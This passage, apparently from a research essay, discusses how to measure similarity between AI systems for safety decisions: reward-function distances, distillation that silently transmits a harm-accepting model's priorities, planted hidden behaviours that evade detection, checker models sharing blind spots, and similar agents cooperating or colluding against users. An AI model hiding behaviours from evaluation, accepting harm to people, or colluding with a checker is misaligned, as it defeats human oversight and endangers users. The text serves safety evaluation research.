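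Regret is often easier to estimate than it sounds. A developer can generate many answers and ask people to grade only those that the learned reward scores highest, plus a sample of the rest for comparison. For agents that act over many steps, training a policy for every candidate reward may take too much compute, and STARC is then a reasonable way to choose which candidates to train on. If the training includes a KL penalty, the comparison must also account for the rewards' scale.

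### Deployment in a new environment

If developers can list the plausible environments, they can compute STARC in each one. Otherwise, they should use EPIC with broad coverage. When Gleave and colleagues tried several deliberately poor coverage distributions, EPIC's ranking of the reward functions changed under only one, NPEC's under two, and the ranking by total returns under all of them.

EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which helps if the true reward is hard to consult, for instance because it requires an expert's judgement. The developer can build a stand-in for the true reward once and compare every candidate with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward. All three distances must use the same coverage distribution, so a gap in the coverage affects all of them.

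Useful planted pairs for this decision include reward functions that, like those in Mirage, differ only in places the agent rarely visits. A measure that can't detect a false goal the developer planted is unlikely to detect one that nobody planted.

### Updated and distilled models

Laboratories often replace a model with an updated version or with a smaller one trained on its answers (distillation). The models in *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) make good planted pairs for this case. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when avoiding it would interfere with a task, and another to avoid the harm. Both copies learned from the same 22 scenarios, but with opposite endings. A third copy, the control, trained on material in the same format without safety content.

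The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding copies are a dangerous pair, and the control and the untrained model are a harmless one. The table shows the gap within each pair on several tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Dangerous pair | Harmless pair |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm to people when it conflicts with a task | 31.4 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Complying with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
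| Complying with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Only the first test clearly separates the dangerous pair. The harmless pair is further apart on both tests of harmful requests, although the differences are small enough to be noise. A developer who checked an updated model only for knowledge and refusals would have missed the change.

Tang and Yen then used these models as teachers, training smaller models only on their correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. One student, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided harm in 59% of the conflicts after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, but in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Its scores on new knowledge questions were 56% and 58%. The training answers contained no harmful requests or refusals, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

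Part of the effect came from about 2% of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap from 28 points to 20. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one student hardly showed it. So distillation doesn't always pass on a teacher's priorities, but it can do so without any visible sign.

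For this decision, a measure should ignore wording and record what the model decides, as the earlier distillation study did with refusals. But it should report each kind of situation separately. Tang and Yen also included scenarios where only property was at risk. The harm-avoiding teacher took the practical action in 87% of these, compared with 92% for the untrained model, so part of the teacher's apparent concern for people may have been general caution.

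Even a good set of scenarios can miss a deliberately hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried ten attacks meant to make models reveal a planted behaviour. The behaviour appeared no more often in models that had it than in matched models without it. A neuron-by-neuron comparison may help if the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one, but not if it is a student model that started from a different base model.

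### A second AI as a checker

When one model checks another, similarity is dangerous because a checker with the same blind spots will approve the resulting mistakes. Ordinary agreement is a poor measure of shared blind spots, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

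κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, averaged over questions. The chance term c_exp is the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same accuracies. If the models give the correct answer with average probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

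A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which makes sense for a checker, since a disagreement alerts somebody to the problem. Because it uses probabilities, it doesn't treat 51% and 49% as opposite answers.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the second checks the first. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, and the second would repeat 10% of the first one's errors. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, and the second repeats half of the first one's errors. Agreement is only 8 percentage points higher, but the second model misses five times as many of the first one's errors.

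Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

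Strong models also learned less from a weaker model's labels when the two models were more similar. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers is better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Choosing a checker from another company therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI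 judge.

Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from five smaller models, ρ was 0.21 and the result 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got 2.2 for nine models from seven families on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72% of the time, barely more than its best member, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often dispute, so some of these shared errors may be a shared way of reading.

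Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was more accurate than that of the mixed panel of eleven, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. Independence alone therefore does not make a good checker. In the yes-or-no example, an independent checker that is right 70% of the time would catch 70% of the first model's errors, instead of 50%, but it would also object to 30% of the correct answers, instead of about 6%.

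The measured average correlation can also fall while majority decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues show that this can happen when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges.

All these figures concern mistakes about facts, reasoning or the quality of answers. A checker might recognise a dangerous action and still approve it. For a safety decision, the developer should therefore compute CAPA on planted failures, such as actions that people have labelled safe or dangerous, and count how often the checker approves the dangerous actions that the first model would take.

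### Agents that cooperate because they are alike

Similar agents may also treat each other differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

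Under evidential decision theory, similarity can give two agents a reason to cooperate, because the theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose both agents are about to defect, and one believes that if it switches to cooperation, the other will also switch with probability b. Switching then earns it 2b on average instead of 1, which is worthwhile if b is above ½. Causal decision theory rejects this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

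In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten choices at each level. Without this information, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its choices, but never cooperated at 100%. Games with more than two players made cooperation much harder.

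Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini would be perfectly similar by any behavioural distance, but both would defect. Similarity alone therefore doesn't predict cooperation, which also depends on how each agent reasons about that similarity.

Kundu and colleagues named ten sources for the similarity score, from moral dilemmas to dice rolls, and most had nearly the same effect on the models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from random coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated the random scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

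In another experiment, five models played each other with similarity scores calculated from their real answers. The average payoff was 1.73 when the scores came from moral dilemmas, where 1 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation. The average fell to 1.02 when the scores came from very hard exam questions, on which the models often gave different answers. The models were the same in both cases, so the choice of benchmark largely determined whether they cooperated.

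To predict whether two agents will cooperate, a developer can ignore their exam answers, personality and style. The developer can instead run both agents through many versions of the game with different payoffs, descriptions and similarity scores. The comparison should record how often each agent cooperates as well as how often their choices match, since two agents that always defect match every time. The developer could test the comparison on pairs built for the purpose, including two identical agents that never cooperate and two different agents that cooperate.

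Developers don't always want similar agents to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues warn that such agents may collude against users or third parties. A checker that resembles the model it checks could therefore fail by making the same mistakes or by colluding with it.

### Combining several systems' values

When a developer adds reward functions together, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are still harmless, but rescaling one of the functions is not. A suitable measure therefore canonicalises the reward functions as STARC does but does not divide them by their size. STARC gives a distance of 0 between R and 10R, while this measure gives nine times the size of R.

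The measure needs a common unit, such as the KL penalty when the systems are reward models for the same training process. Another option is to divide each canonicalised reward by the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can earn, which Skalse and colleagues prove is allowed in a STARC distance. Adding the rescaled rewards amounts to relative utilitarianism applied to policies, so a terrible policy that nobody would choose can again affect the result. It also gives each system's full range of returns equal weight, which is a moral or practical choice rather than a fact about the systems.

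Gleave and colleagues suggest that when no true reward is available, developers could group reward models trained in different ways, and that the larger groups are more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the models' errors are largely independent. If the models share many errors, a developer who averages all the scores would give the largest group too much weight.

### When nobody knows the use in advance

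A laboratory that publishes a reward model or a set of weights can't know what others will do with it, so it seems unable to use a procedure that starts by naming the decision.

One response is to choose a measure that ignores fewer differences. Someone who doesn't know whether training will find the best policy can compare whole policy orderings, and someone who doesn't know the environment can count S′-redistribution as a difference. This causes more false alarms, but a false alarm usually leads to some extra investigation, while a missed difference may do much more harm.

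Developers can also report several measures that miss different things, so that a difference goes undetected only if every measure misses it. In the examples with winning and losing, STARC missed one difference and EPIC nearly missed another, but computing both scores would have revealed both differences. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for learning rewards. If two kinds of data each rule out rewards that the other can't, combining them narrows down the reward further than using either alone.

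For language models, total variation works fairly well when the use is unknown, because the guarantee Price and colleagues describe holds however the answers are marked. It doesn't help with unknown prompts or show what a difference consists of. For the second problem, developers can use the kind of model diffing that Kempf and colleagues tested.

These replies don't produce a measure that suits every purpose. High similarity is reassuring for an updated model but worrying for a checker, so no single score can indicate safety in both cases. Whoever publishes a score should therefore state what it ignores and which inputs it covers, so that later users can check whether it applies to their decision. Qiao and colleagues do this for their behavioural distances by making the invariance assumptions explicit.

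### When the measure becomes a target

A more serious objection is that a measure may stop working once developers train systems to score well on it. For example, researchers could change an image classifier's CKA scores almost at will, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Kundu and colleagues similarly warn that agents could be manipulated into cooperating by false similarity scores.

If a measure ignores only harmless changes, training can't exploit its exact invariances to hide harmful ones. Training can still exploit low sensitivity and poor coverage. For example, a reward function like Mirage would pass a check based on an expert's routes, so minimising the measured distance would put no pressure on training to remove the false goal.

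Developers can make such exploitation harder by training on one set of situations, checking on another with different coverage, and keeping at least one measure out of training. They should also build new planted pairs after training, because a system may have learned to pass the old ones.

A measure can become a target through selection even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a flawed training process always produces a dangerous model, and a check misses the danger 5% of the time. If the developer retrains until a model passes, and the attempts are independent, the probability that a dangerous model passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting the number of attempts along with the final score would let others judge how strong the evidence from a pass is. When a model fails, the developer should also look for the cause, because retraining without fixing it gives the same fault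 another chance to go undetected.
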